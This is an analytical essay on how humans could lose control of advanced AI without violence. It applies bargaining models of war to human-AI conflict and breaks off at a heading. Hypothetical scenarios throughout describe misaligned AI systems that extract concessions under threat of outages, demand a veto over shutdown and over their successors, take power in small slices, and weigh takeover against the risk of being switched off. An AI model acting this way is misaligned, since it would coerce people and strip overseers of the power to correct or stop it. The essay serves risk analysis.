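# Losing control of advanced AI without violence: negotiated concessions, gradual disempowerment, and how to count and rank the risk

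## What losing control of AI without violence means

Non-violent loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which humans become unable, without any armed conflict or mass killing, to correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their lives. The idea comes from research on catastrophic risk from AI, where the best-known scenarios involve a hostile machine that quickly overpowers humanity. A newer literature describes slower and quieter routes to losing control, which two invented countries can illustrate.

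In a hypothetical case, a country lets AI systems run its power grid, ports and payments, and the systems come to pursue goals of their own. They ask for a rule against switching any of them off without a hearing. Ministers agree because refusing could mean weeks without electricity. The next year the systems ask for a tenth of all new generating capacity, and later for a veto over the design of their successors. The government grants each demand because doing so is less harmful than the stoppage that would follow a refusal. Once it has granted the veto, it has little power left to refuse further demands.

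In the other country, nobody demands anything. A bank lets an AI system set its lending terms because its competitors already do. Hospitals, insurers and ministries follow, mostly with good results. The staff who made these decisions retire, and nobody trains replacements. Twenty years later, parliament votes to return pensions policy to human control. It discovers that no official understands the rules, that markets would collapse during the changeover, and that its only advice on how to proceed comes from the systems it wants to remove.

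### The terms

Both countries end in loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed bills, policy reports and research papers and found no consensus on a definition, even on whether the loss must be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025), so a failure of a few hours could qualify. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts, is stricter and requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, 2026).

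The stricter definition suits this subject better, because people delegate decisions all the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes ordinary delegation, which leaves people the means to change objectives, rules and authority, from the existential concern, which begins when they permanently lose those means.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both AI systems that undermine human control and humans who passively cede it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) labels much the same contrast "active" and "passive". Active loss of control can also be non-violent, as it was when the AI systems extracted a veto from their government without anyone dying.

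A related term, "AI takeover", means that AI systems which humans do not control come to hold effectively all power. Authors disagree about whether power gained by trade or gift counts. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only when AI systems actively seize power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, prefers "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort, but he does not count voluntary transfers of power as loss of control. By his usage, the country with the pensions problem has not lost control as long as its AI systems never seek power in ways their users and designers did not intend.

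A concession is something of value, such as resources, legal rights or authority, that one side gives up to avoid a worse outcome. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative when only the human share falls. For example, people may live better than their grandparents did while AI systems own most of the economy. It is absolute when people can no longer secure basic needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the source of the terms "relative" and "absolute" disempowerment, describes the absolute form in politics as a state whose citizens live under laws they cannot understand and struggle to keep basic autonomy.

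### Misaligned goals and the pull towards power

A misaligned AI acts on goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because developers train a system on a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to predict the next word when the real aim is a helpful and accurate product. Later safety training may not carry over to every input, and users can sometimes get round it by writing in a language that was rare in the training data. Carlsmith's 2021 argument for AI risk relied on the stronger premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, as the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Humans can also lose control of systems that behave well. *Reframing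 AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misaligned goals as one of several ways to lose control, alongside the inability to set or reset goals.

Misaligned goals matter more because they tend to give an AI a reason to seek power. Money, computing hardware and freedom from interference help with almost any project, so an AI that plans towards a goal may seek them whatever the goal is. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The strength of this incentive depends on the goal's scope. Bales compares a trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, by any method and over any length of time, with one that aims to advise on a single trade within the next minute. Only the first has a reason to accumulate resources without end. It is unclear whether companies will build systems with such open-ended goals. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that optimises over unbounded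 time, but notes that customers will want help with tasks such as growing a company over five years. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

### How humans could lose power, and why AI gaining it is not enough

Bales distinguishes several possible meanings of "human disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over someone, where power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who sets the training with the players' consent, and for their benefit, has legitimate power over them and so does not disempower them. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, social ties and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

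These losses can occur separately. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society on them, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. People there still have the power to live well but have no say in most of what happens, so their loss of power is relative, not absolute. Many peaceful outcomes would probably be like this, which is one reason people disagree so sharply about how bad they would be.

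The argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it confuses two meanings of "power," as Bales shows. When one party gains power over others, someone else loses power by definition. But instrumental convergence concerns power to do things, which one party can gain without taking it from anybody. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients.

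The argument needs a further step to reach human disempowerment, and Bales offers two. AI systems might seek power over humans to direct their labour or stop them from interfering. Or they might take resources that humans need, without seeking to control anybody. These steps are possible but not automatic. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI becomes vastly more capable than humans and pursues unbounded goals, but that the existing arguments for those two premises are speculative.

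### Four paths without war

What separates the non-violent paths from one another is the mechanism that moves power, and with it who acts and what humans consent to.

In concession under threat, the AI acts first by making clear, perhaps without saying so, that refusing will leave humans worse off than agreeing. Humans then consent under duress, as the ministers did over the power grid, and the AI doesn't have to carry out the threat. A stronger party may also have reason to leave the weaker one something. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and finds that it takes some but not all of what they produce, because humans can make plunder unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to subsist on. This result holds only if the AI still wants what humans make. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under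 Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a formal bargaining model to argue that a settlement both sides accept can still leave humans worse off than they were before advanced AI existed.

Humans could lose control through voluntary trade, in which AI systems sell services, earn money and buy assets without threatening anyone. Both parties to each sale consent and judge themselves better off, but the sum of many trades may move most of the world's wealth out of human hands without the consent of people who took no part in them. Bales notes that critics have accused trade institutions among humans, from the Bretton Woods bodies to China's Belt and Road programme, of working as instruments of power, so an economic relationship with AI could end in disempowerment too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that mutually beneficial agreements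 depend on a balance of power and that AI built to do what humans do resembles an invasive species more than a trading partner.

When competition drives organisations to delegate decisions to AI, humans take nearly all the steps that lead to the loss of control. Firms and ministries hand over decisions because rivals have done so or because they have come to trust the results, and the AI systems need not have goals of their own. Each organisation consents to its own step, but nobody is asked to approve the combined effect. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, report that experts who fear this path consider it especially likely in military settings, where commanders may worry about falling behind less hesitant opponents.

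Deliberate handover is an open decision to give AI systems authority and let them keep it. Carlsmith gives two motives. One is usefulness, as when a company makes an AI its chief executive or a city puts robots in its police force. The other is moral, since people may conclude that AI systems are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, and that they deserve rights, property or a part in politics. Consent is clearest in deliberate handover, but a government still decides for citizens who voted against it, and one generation decides for its descendants. Manipulation would invalidate that consent. Amadori and colleagues record fears that an AI might make itself indispensable to powerful people, or get the public emotionally attached to it, and then be given power it could not have taken.

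Carlsmith's definition divides these cases differently. Power that humans yield under coercion or manipulation is not a voluntary transfer, so the grid country has lost control under this definition. Honest exchange, delegation and handover do not count unless the AI systems later "go rogue", meaning that they seek power in ways that neither users nor designers intended. A probability of loss of control under this definition therefore leaves out much of non-violent loss of control.

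Real cases would probably mix the mechanisms. Carlsmith describes a spectrum from an AI that has been given almost no power and escapes a locked laboratory to AI systems that already run the companies, courts and armies when they turn on their users. An AI that a dictator has put in general command of the army goes rogue if it refuses to give the army back when asked, but not if it invades a neighbour as instructed.

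A massacre can also follow peaceful acceptance of AI rule. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a minority of humanity accepts two AI systems as its government, and a world war follows between those who accept the new rulers and those who do not. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives while their rulers build an economy that can run without people. They never notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate matters of security. The rulers then harvest humans as raw material. It helps to judge such a case by when humans lost the ability to reverse course, which may happen long before anyone suffers harm.

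### Why the best-known accounts describe a sudden seizure

*Signals in the Noise* observes that early writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either under human control or not. Carlsmith's account of what it takes for an AI to go rogue helps explain why this writing emphasized AI seizing power. The AI must make plans, act on them, stick to them, and include rogue plans among those it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions. Finally, going rogue must look better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative. Classic accounts discuss this last condition least.

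Carlsmith illustrates it with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She puts her chance of success at about one half. Success brings \$10 million and a life on the run; failure may bring prison. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job (*S*, satisfaction), how much she wants the money in those circumstances (*A*, ambition), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing on the way (*I*, inhibition), and how much she fears failure (*F*, failure aversion). Carlsmith sets this out in words and diagrams. With *p* for the chance of success, a simple expected-value version says that she steals if

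$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S$$

With invented values of *A* = 10, *I* = 2, *F* = 6 and *S* = 3, the left side is 1 at even odds, and she stays at her desk.

The classic accounts assume an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith points out that this assumption greatly simplifies the AI's decision. Fear of failure no longer deters the AI when success is nearly certain, and when it has many ways to win, it can probably find one that violates none of its inhibitions. The inequality then reduces to *A* > *S*, and an AI that sees even a slight benefit in ruling the world will try to. Under this assumption, the AI has little reason to bargain, and sudden seizure is the natural prediction.

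It is uncertain whether the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very fast, but expects many slightly weaker AI systems to exist by then, some of them guarding against the new one. Without the advantage, every term in the inequality matters again. Bales adds that humans might retaliate with the AI systems they still control, or ally with some AI systems against others, so trade could serve an AI better than force. Bales also doubts that there must be a period in which AI would want power over people, or that such a period must last long. The AI would have to be strong enough to overpower humans but still have something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance, a range of capability Bales calls the Goldilocks zone.

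Concessions work by raising *S*. If the employee's odds improve to 80 percent, the left side rises to 5.2, above her satisfaction of 3. An employer who sees this coming can keep her honest by improving her pay until *S* passes 5.2. At 99 percent, *S* would have to pass about 7.9. An AI whose chances of winning keep growing could draw a similar series of concessions from a government without ever fighting, provided the government can still make them and both sides expect the bargain to hold.

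Delegation raises *p*. Carlsmith notes that AI systems can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they do most of the security work, and coerce people more easily if they run the army and the police. The country that spent twenty years handing over its decisions has been improving the AI systems' odds all along, even if they have not yet demanded anything.

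## Predicting whether a conflict ends in fighting or in concessions

Carlsmith's employee decides alone whether to steal, but in a conflict between humans and AI, both sides make decisions. An AI that could gain by fighting may gain more by accepting what humans offer it to stay peaceful. Political scientists study such choices with the bargaining model of war, which they developed to explain why states fight even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

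In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives the example of two people who can either agree how to split \$100 or fight over it. A fight costs each of them \$20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth \$30 to each on average. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than \$30. The settlements that both sides prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. This range exists because fighting is costly, so to explain a war, one has to show why the two sides did not settle within it.

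In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. A single system, a swarm of copies or a large AI-run corporation would face the same choices, even without a government of its own, as long as it had the resources for sustained, large-scale violence.

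### From the odds of victory to a settlement

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war and *d* the fraction of all resources that the war would destroy. If the winner takes whatever remains, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. These values are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement.

Goldstein gives the two values as the limits of a possible bargain, but each is a share for a different party, so they need converting to one scale. Let *x* be the AI's share in a settlement. The AI accepts any *x* above *p*(1 − *d*). Humans keep 1 − *x* and prefer peace as long as that exceeds (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range is therefore

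$$p(1-d) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

The range always has width *d*, the amount that peace saves. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives the same range for two states disputing territory. If war would destroy a fifth of everything (*d* = 0.2), the limits are as follows.

| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI accepts | Most that humans concede | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
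| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.24 |

In the last row of the table, humans would rather live on 4 percent of the resources than fight. Powell points out that whenever both sides know the odds and can trust each other to keep a deal, the weaker side prefers to concede, no matter how large the concession, because fighting would always leave it worse off. Humans could therefore lose nearly everything even if a forecast of no war with AI is correct.

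Where a settlement falls within the range depends on bargaining power. If humans can make a final offer that the AI must take or leave, they offer just enough to prevent war and keep the whole saving. If the AI can make such an offer, it keeps the saving instead. At *p* = 0.95, humans end up with 24 percent if they make the offer and 4 percent if the AI does.

The AI has a credible threat only if war is worth more to it than what it already holds, a condition that is easy to meet when it holds very little. An AI that controls 5 percent of resources would gain from a war, on average, if its chance of winning were above about 6 percent. This assumes that the AI is indifferent to risk and would lose only its 5 percent if defeated.

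A single *d* also leaves out how unequal the two sides' losses could be. Fearon gives each side its own cost of war, measured relative to the value of what is at stake. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war would bring losses equivalent to 0.1 of the total for the AI but 0.5 for humans, because so many of them would die. The AI would settle for anything above 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Humans would be willing to concede up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which means giving up everything to avoid a war they had an even chance of winning.

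The existence of a range depends on three further assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon considers the last assumption safer than it looks, since parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisible stakes never remove the range, because two sides could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. However, they may have no way to make the loser accept the result.

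### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein expects three things to cause wars between humans and AI: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on how a war is fought. Where a cause is absent, the model predicts concessions by the weaker side rather than no change.

If both people in the \$100 example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at \$80, and no split can satisfy them both. In the model with *p* and *d*, the range of acceptable deals disappears when the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate of the AI's chances by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.2, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI puts its chances at 0.7 and so demands at least 0.56. If the humans put the AI's chances at 0.5, they will concede up to 0.60, and a deal is possible. If they put the AI's chances at 0.4, they will concede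 at most 0.52, and the two sides fight.

Goldstein thinks large gaps between the two sides' estimates of their chances are likely because an AI's strength in war is hard to judge. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. There has never been such a war, its main weapons may be digital, and biological weapons might have no effect on the AI. The AI's plans would come out of a training process that its developers cannot read, and it might make decisions far faster than people do. Uncertainty shared equally by both sides would not make war likely, but humans and AI may analyse the same evidence differently, and some leaders may refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a docile tool. A government that is certain of victory would concede no more than 0.20, so it would fight any AI that rated its own chances above 0.25.

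Fearon adds that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. In principle, they could tell each other what they know, but both have a reason to exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, so neither can take the other's word for it. Proving strength may also reduce it. For example, an AI that demonstrated its power by revealing a flaw in a country's air defences would soon lose the use of that flaw.

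Uncertainty can cause war even without overconfidence. Powell describes the choice as a trade-off between risk and return. A larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it. Suppose humans think the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The AI would accept an offer of 0.72 in either case, leaving humans with 0.28. Only the weaker AI would accept an offer of 0.40, so humans would have an even chance of keeping 0.60 or fighting a war worth 0.08 to them, for an average of 0.34. The low offer is therefore better for humans on average, although it carries a 50 percent risk of war. The larger offer becomes the better choice only if humans think there is more than about a 62 percent chance that they face the stronger AI.

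To reduce this risk, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems reason internally, and war games. These measures would make war less likely, but some of the conflicts that would have ended in war would end in concessions instead. A government that learns for certain that it faces the stronger AI will stop risking war and hand over 0.72.

### When AI power is growing

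Two sides that agree about today's odds may still fight if they expect the odds to change. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain strength. Performance improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may increasingly help build better ones. Humans might attack while they are still ahead, or the AI might foresee this and attack first.

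A war that a declining power starts for this reason is called a preventive war. Fearon shows that the declining power fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, rather than a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power. By this argument, humans would fight a preventive war against AI to escape a non-violent loss of control.

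A two-period example shows when they would do so. The two sides divide resources worth 1 in each period, and a war settles the division permanently. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning in the first period. After that its chances rise, and it can then limit humans to the least they will accept.

If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period, or 1.12 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1, the whole amount, in the first period. If the AI's chance of winning then rises to 0.7, humans get 0.24 in the second period, for a total of 1.24, so they prefer peace. If it rises to 0.9 instead, they get only 0.08 in the second period, for a total of 1.08, so they do better to fight early.

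The AI would promise humans a larger share later to avoid this war, but nothing would make it keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

A generous first period matters less when more periods follow it. If there are five periods and the AI's chances of winning jump from 0.3 to 0.7 after the first, fighting at once is worth 5 × 0.56 = 2.80 to humans, while peace is worth at most 1 + (4 × 0.24) = 1.96. The same jump allowed peace over two periods but now leads to war. Even if humans could claim the whole saving from peace in the later periods, they would get only 2.76. Both sides would be better off with a fixed split of 60 percent for humans and 40 percent for the AI, which is worth 3.0 to humans and 2.0 to the AI, compared with 2.8 and 1.2 from war. But the AI could demand 76 percent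 from the second period onward.

Now suppose the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. To prevent war in any period, the AI must leave humans enough to make up for what they would lose by fighting in the next period instead of now.

| Period | AI's chance of winning | Value to humans of fighting now | Share the AI must leave humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.80 | 0.88 |
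| 2 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the first period, for example, the AI must leave humans a share of 2.80 − 1.92 = 0.88. The required share never exceeds 1, so the AI can always offer it and humans never have a reason to fight. The AI gains as much power in total as in the example that ended in war, but here the result is five peaceful settlements, and humans finish with less than a quarter of the resources.

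Powell's general rule for a single jump in a rival's chance of winning is that the declining side fights if it cares enough about the future and the jump, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is greater than *d*. With *d* = 0.2, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points. This applies when humans can claim what peace saves after the jump. If the AI makes all the demands, a smaller jump can be enough to cause fighting.

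Under this rule, if war would destroy half of everything, no jump in the AI's chance of winning is large enough to justify a preventive war. If war would destroy a fifth, the jump must exceed 25 points, which is impossible once the AI already has a 75 percent chance of winning. The danger of preventive war is therefore greatest while humans are still fairly strong. After that, the model predicts concessions if both sides agree about the odds.

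Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI systems. In the five-period example, slower growth prevents the war, but humans still lose ground in every period and would stop losing it only if the odds stopped changing.

The AI may have its own reason to accept a limit. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. An AI that slowed its growth to ten points per period would get 2.2 from peace instead of 1.2 from war. It would still have to convince humans that it had slowed down.

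A first-strike advantage causes the same kind of problem, because a side that waits lets its opponent strike first. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.4 if humans did. The AI can then expect a share of 0.56 from attacking first, and humans can expect 0.48 from doing so. These add up to more than 1, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. He found no leaders who reasoned this way even in July 1914, and he thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems harder to solve by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept.

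Powell shows that a state may also prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Humans who had to guard a powerful AI indefinitely could face a similar choice.

### Concessions that shift power

In the examples so far, the AI grew stronger whatever humans did. But in the country whose AI systems ran the power grid, the concessions themselves made the AI stronger. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that the side facing a first demand of this kind would generally not refuse it, even though it could see where conceding would lead.

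In this model two states divide territory, and each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. One state makes a demand in every period, and the other accepts it or fights. As long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in power, war never breaks out. Each time, the first state demands the most that its opponent will give up without fighting. Fearon calls these repeated small demands "salami tactics".

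In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice has the size

$$c(1-\delta)^2$$

Here *c* is what a war would cost the side that concedes, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose *δ* = 0.9, so everything from now on is worth 10, and a war would cost humans a fifth of this (*c* = 2). An AI that starts with 30 percent of the resources then takes another 2 percent in each period and has all of them after 35 periods.

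If the resources had no effect on power, the same AI would take 20 percent at once and never ask for more. Humans resist harder when a concession will weaken them later, and each slice is only a tenth as large, but the next slice is never worth fighting over. Fearon notes that a state near the end of this process prefers to "go out of business" without a fight.

Concessions don't always continue until one side has everything. That depends on how strongly a change in resources affects the odds of winning a war when the sides are about equal. If the effect is strong, the side that starts ahead usually absorbs all or nearly all of the other, whereas a weak effect leads to a stable division. For example, if each percentage point of resources adds only half a percentage point to the chance of winning, and the losses from war are the same as before, the AI's demands stop when it holds 90 percent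 of the resources. The stable division is closer to equal if war would do less damage or if humans care more about the future, because both make humans more willing to fight. Nobody knows which pattern would hold for computing power, money and legal authority.

War becomes possible again when a single concession would cause a jump in power. In disputes over territory, the concession might be a mountain pass or a riverbank. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the resources, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make fighting certain. When *d* = 0.2, this is again 25 points.

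Goldstein discusses a right to self-improvement, which makes an AI stronger, and an off-switch, which weakens an AI that accepts it. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right shifts power a little. But in the 1996 model, small shifts are what the weaker side concedes. Humans could grant self-improvement in small steps, for instance by raising a limit on computing power a little each year, so it seems more likely to lead to gradual loss than to war. An off-switch is harder to divide and therefore more dangerous to bargain over. Even so, the AI systems that ran the power grid began to divide it by asking only for a hearing before any shutdown.

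Fearon also considers stakes that can be divided only into large units. A side that cares enough about the future will fight before it gives up even the smallest unit, so the current division stays in place unless one side would rather fight than accept it. Humans could try to use this by combining their controls over AI into a package that they can only keep or surrender whole. Such a package would be hard to take from them gradually, but a dispute over it would be more likely to end in war.

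Czechoslovakia made this kind of concession without fighting in 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region that contained much of Czechoslovakia's defences, and the Czechoslovak government gave it up. Less than six months later, German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and the Czechoslovak army did not resist. Powell cites the crisis as an example of bargaining over a source of military power.

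Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland without a war, even though it was a large lump. This is consistent with the model, because without its allies Czechoslovakia already had little chance of winning, and a state in that position has little to save by fighting early. Britain was stronger, and it eventually fought. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s in the hope of satisfying Hitler. After Germany occupied Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that no concessions it was willing to make would ever satisfy him, and it went to war. Better information made war more likely in this case because it revealed a commitment problem.

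Very weak states sometimes fight. Fearon's examples include Finland against the Soviet Union in 1939 and Chechnya against Russia in 1994. These states may have wanted a reputation for being hard to conquer or hoped that other powers would help, or their leaders may have had different interests from their citizens. A prediction that humans would concede to a much stronger AI should allow for all of these possibilities.

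### Limits on how a war is fought

Goldstein's remaining cause of war concerns escalation. Enemies often limit their wars without a formal agreement by respecting focal points, which are lines that both sides can recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. For example, a state may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

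Goldstein argues that many of these lines would be missing from a war with AI. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. He illustrates the danger with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a side that expects total war has reason to wage it too.

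This better explains how a war might escalate than why one would start. Fearon thinks two parties who face only this kind of coordination problem should be able to solve it by talking. The prospect of total war also raises *d*, which widens the bargaining range. With *p* = 0.7, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.6 widens the range of what humans might keep from 24–44 percent to 12–72 percent. Both sides then have more to gain from peace, and much more depends on who bargains better.

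If focal points existed, a war could be short and limited. With *d* = 0.05, humans would keep between 28.5 and 33.5 percent in a settlement, but a disagreement of just over five points about the odds would be enough to start a war. Goldstein suggests creating focal points deliberately, by giving AI systems their own territory or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. According to the bargaining model, such steps would make a war less destructive but could also make a small war more likely and reduce the pressure on humans to concede.

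### Whether compromise always beats war

Some optimists about AI argue that even misaligned systems would rather compromise than fight. A capable AI could earn what it wants by working and trading. A takeover plot might fail or be discovered, and it becomes riskier with every ally it needs. War also wastes resources that the parties could have shared.

The bargaining model supports most of this. It also shows how much depends on the parties being well informed and able to make binding agreements. Courts can make agreements binding as long as they are stronger than the parties before them. If AI systems become stronger than the courts, the commitment problem returns.

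The optimistic argument also covers only violence. At *p* = 0.95, a compromise is better than war for both sides, but it leaves humans with between 4 and 24 percent of the resources. Whether they would then be better off than before advanced AI existed depends on the total amount of resources.

Both the argument and the model treat humanity as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a government may choose war over a settlement that would be better for its country, if victory would help the government stay in power. Goldstein worries that leaders might start a conflict with AI to distract voters from lost jobs. It seems just as possible that a leader who personally benefits from an AI's support would concede more than the country needs to.

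### A model that leaves no room for bargaining

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) reaches the much more pessimistic result that no stable peace exists if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover and both sides know this.

In this model an AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it runs. Humans shut it down with a fixed probability *s* in each period. The AI can instead seize control at a one-time cost *C*, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown for good. If *γ* is the weight that the AI gives to the next period's reward compared with this one's, the two options are worth

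$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-s)} \qquad V_{\text{takeover}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C$$

With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 to the AI and takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains from a takeover whenever *C* is below 48.75. Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Humans will not trust an AI that would gain by fighting, and an AI that expects to be shut down has no reason to cooperate, so both choose conflict. Peace is possible only if the AI would lose by fighting, for example because it places a large negative value on harming humans.

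In this game, humans cannot pay the AI or promise to leave it running, and the AI cannot ask them to. If the two sides could bargain, Saklakov's formulas would allow peace. Suppose that a takeover would cost the AI 10 and is therefore worth 89 to it. Cooperation would be worth just as much if humans reduced the risk of shutdown from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent per period. They could also leave the risk at 1 percent and pay the AI 77 percent more for every period it spends under their control. Paying would take only resources, whereas reducing the risk of shutdown that far would mean giving up most of their power to stop the AI.

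Both deals would require the two sides to trust each other's promises. Saklakov's result is best read as describing what happens when no such trust is possible. It doesn't show that conflict is inevitable when the sides can bargain. The assumptions are also hard to combine, because if an AI's takeover were certain to succeed, humans might no longer be able to shut it down first.

### When AI is far stronger than humanity

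Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, a settlement leaves humans with between 1 and 2 percent. Both sides would still prefer a settlement in that range to war, but the AI would gain so little from peace that it might not bother to negotiate. A disagreement of about one percentage point over the odds of winning would also be enough to rule out a deal. The model's general prediction that the parties will settle is therefore unreliable in this case.

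An AI with a high chance of winning may still lose a lot in a war. Suppose it is certain to win, but the fighting would destroy 30 percent of what it wants, perhaps because it still depends on factories and power stations that people run. It would accept any settlement that gave it more than 70 percent. Humans would get nothing from a war, so they would accept any share. When they are certain to lose, the most they can hope to keep is the share that a war would destroy, which here is 30 percent.

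## Working out what a peaceful settlement would leave humans

The share of the economy that humans keep doesn't show whether they gain or lose from advanced AI, because thirty percent of a large economy can be worth more than the whole of a small one. Humans gain only if the settlement leaves them better off than they were before advanced AI existed (the pre-AI baseline). Bargaining doesn't guarantee them this baseline. Each side can refuse a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be without one (its disagreement point), but it isn't guaranteed anything better.

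Mohseni argues that a bargain with AI could leave humans much worse off than they were before, even if both sides prefer it to no deal and nobody uses force. Suppose a village has always had the whole flow of a river, and a company then builds a dam upstream. If talks with the company fail, the village will get a tenth of the water, so it accepts an offer of a fifth. The village does better than it would have without a deal, but it has lost four-fifths of the water it had before the dam.

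Critics of the hope that a misaligned AI would negotiate had already reached a similar conclusion without a formal model, by asking what each side would have if talks failed. They argued that an AI sure to win a war would concede no more than it would lose by fighting, so people could secure today's living standards only if they could destroy about as much as they need to live on.

Humans need a lot of land. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would occupy about 4 percent of the world's land. Whether a small share would be enough therefore depends on whether the two sides are dividing the universe or only Earth. *Agenda*, a research plan for trade with partly misaligned AI, describes an AI that demands 99.9 percent of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest. That would be far more than humans have ever had, but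 the same share of Earth's land would be an area about the size of Bangladesh.

### The model

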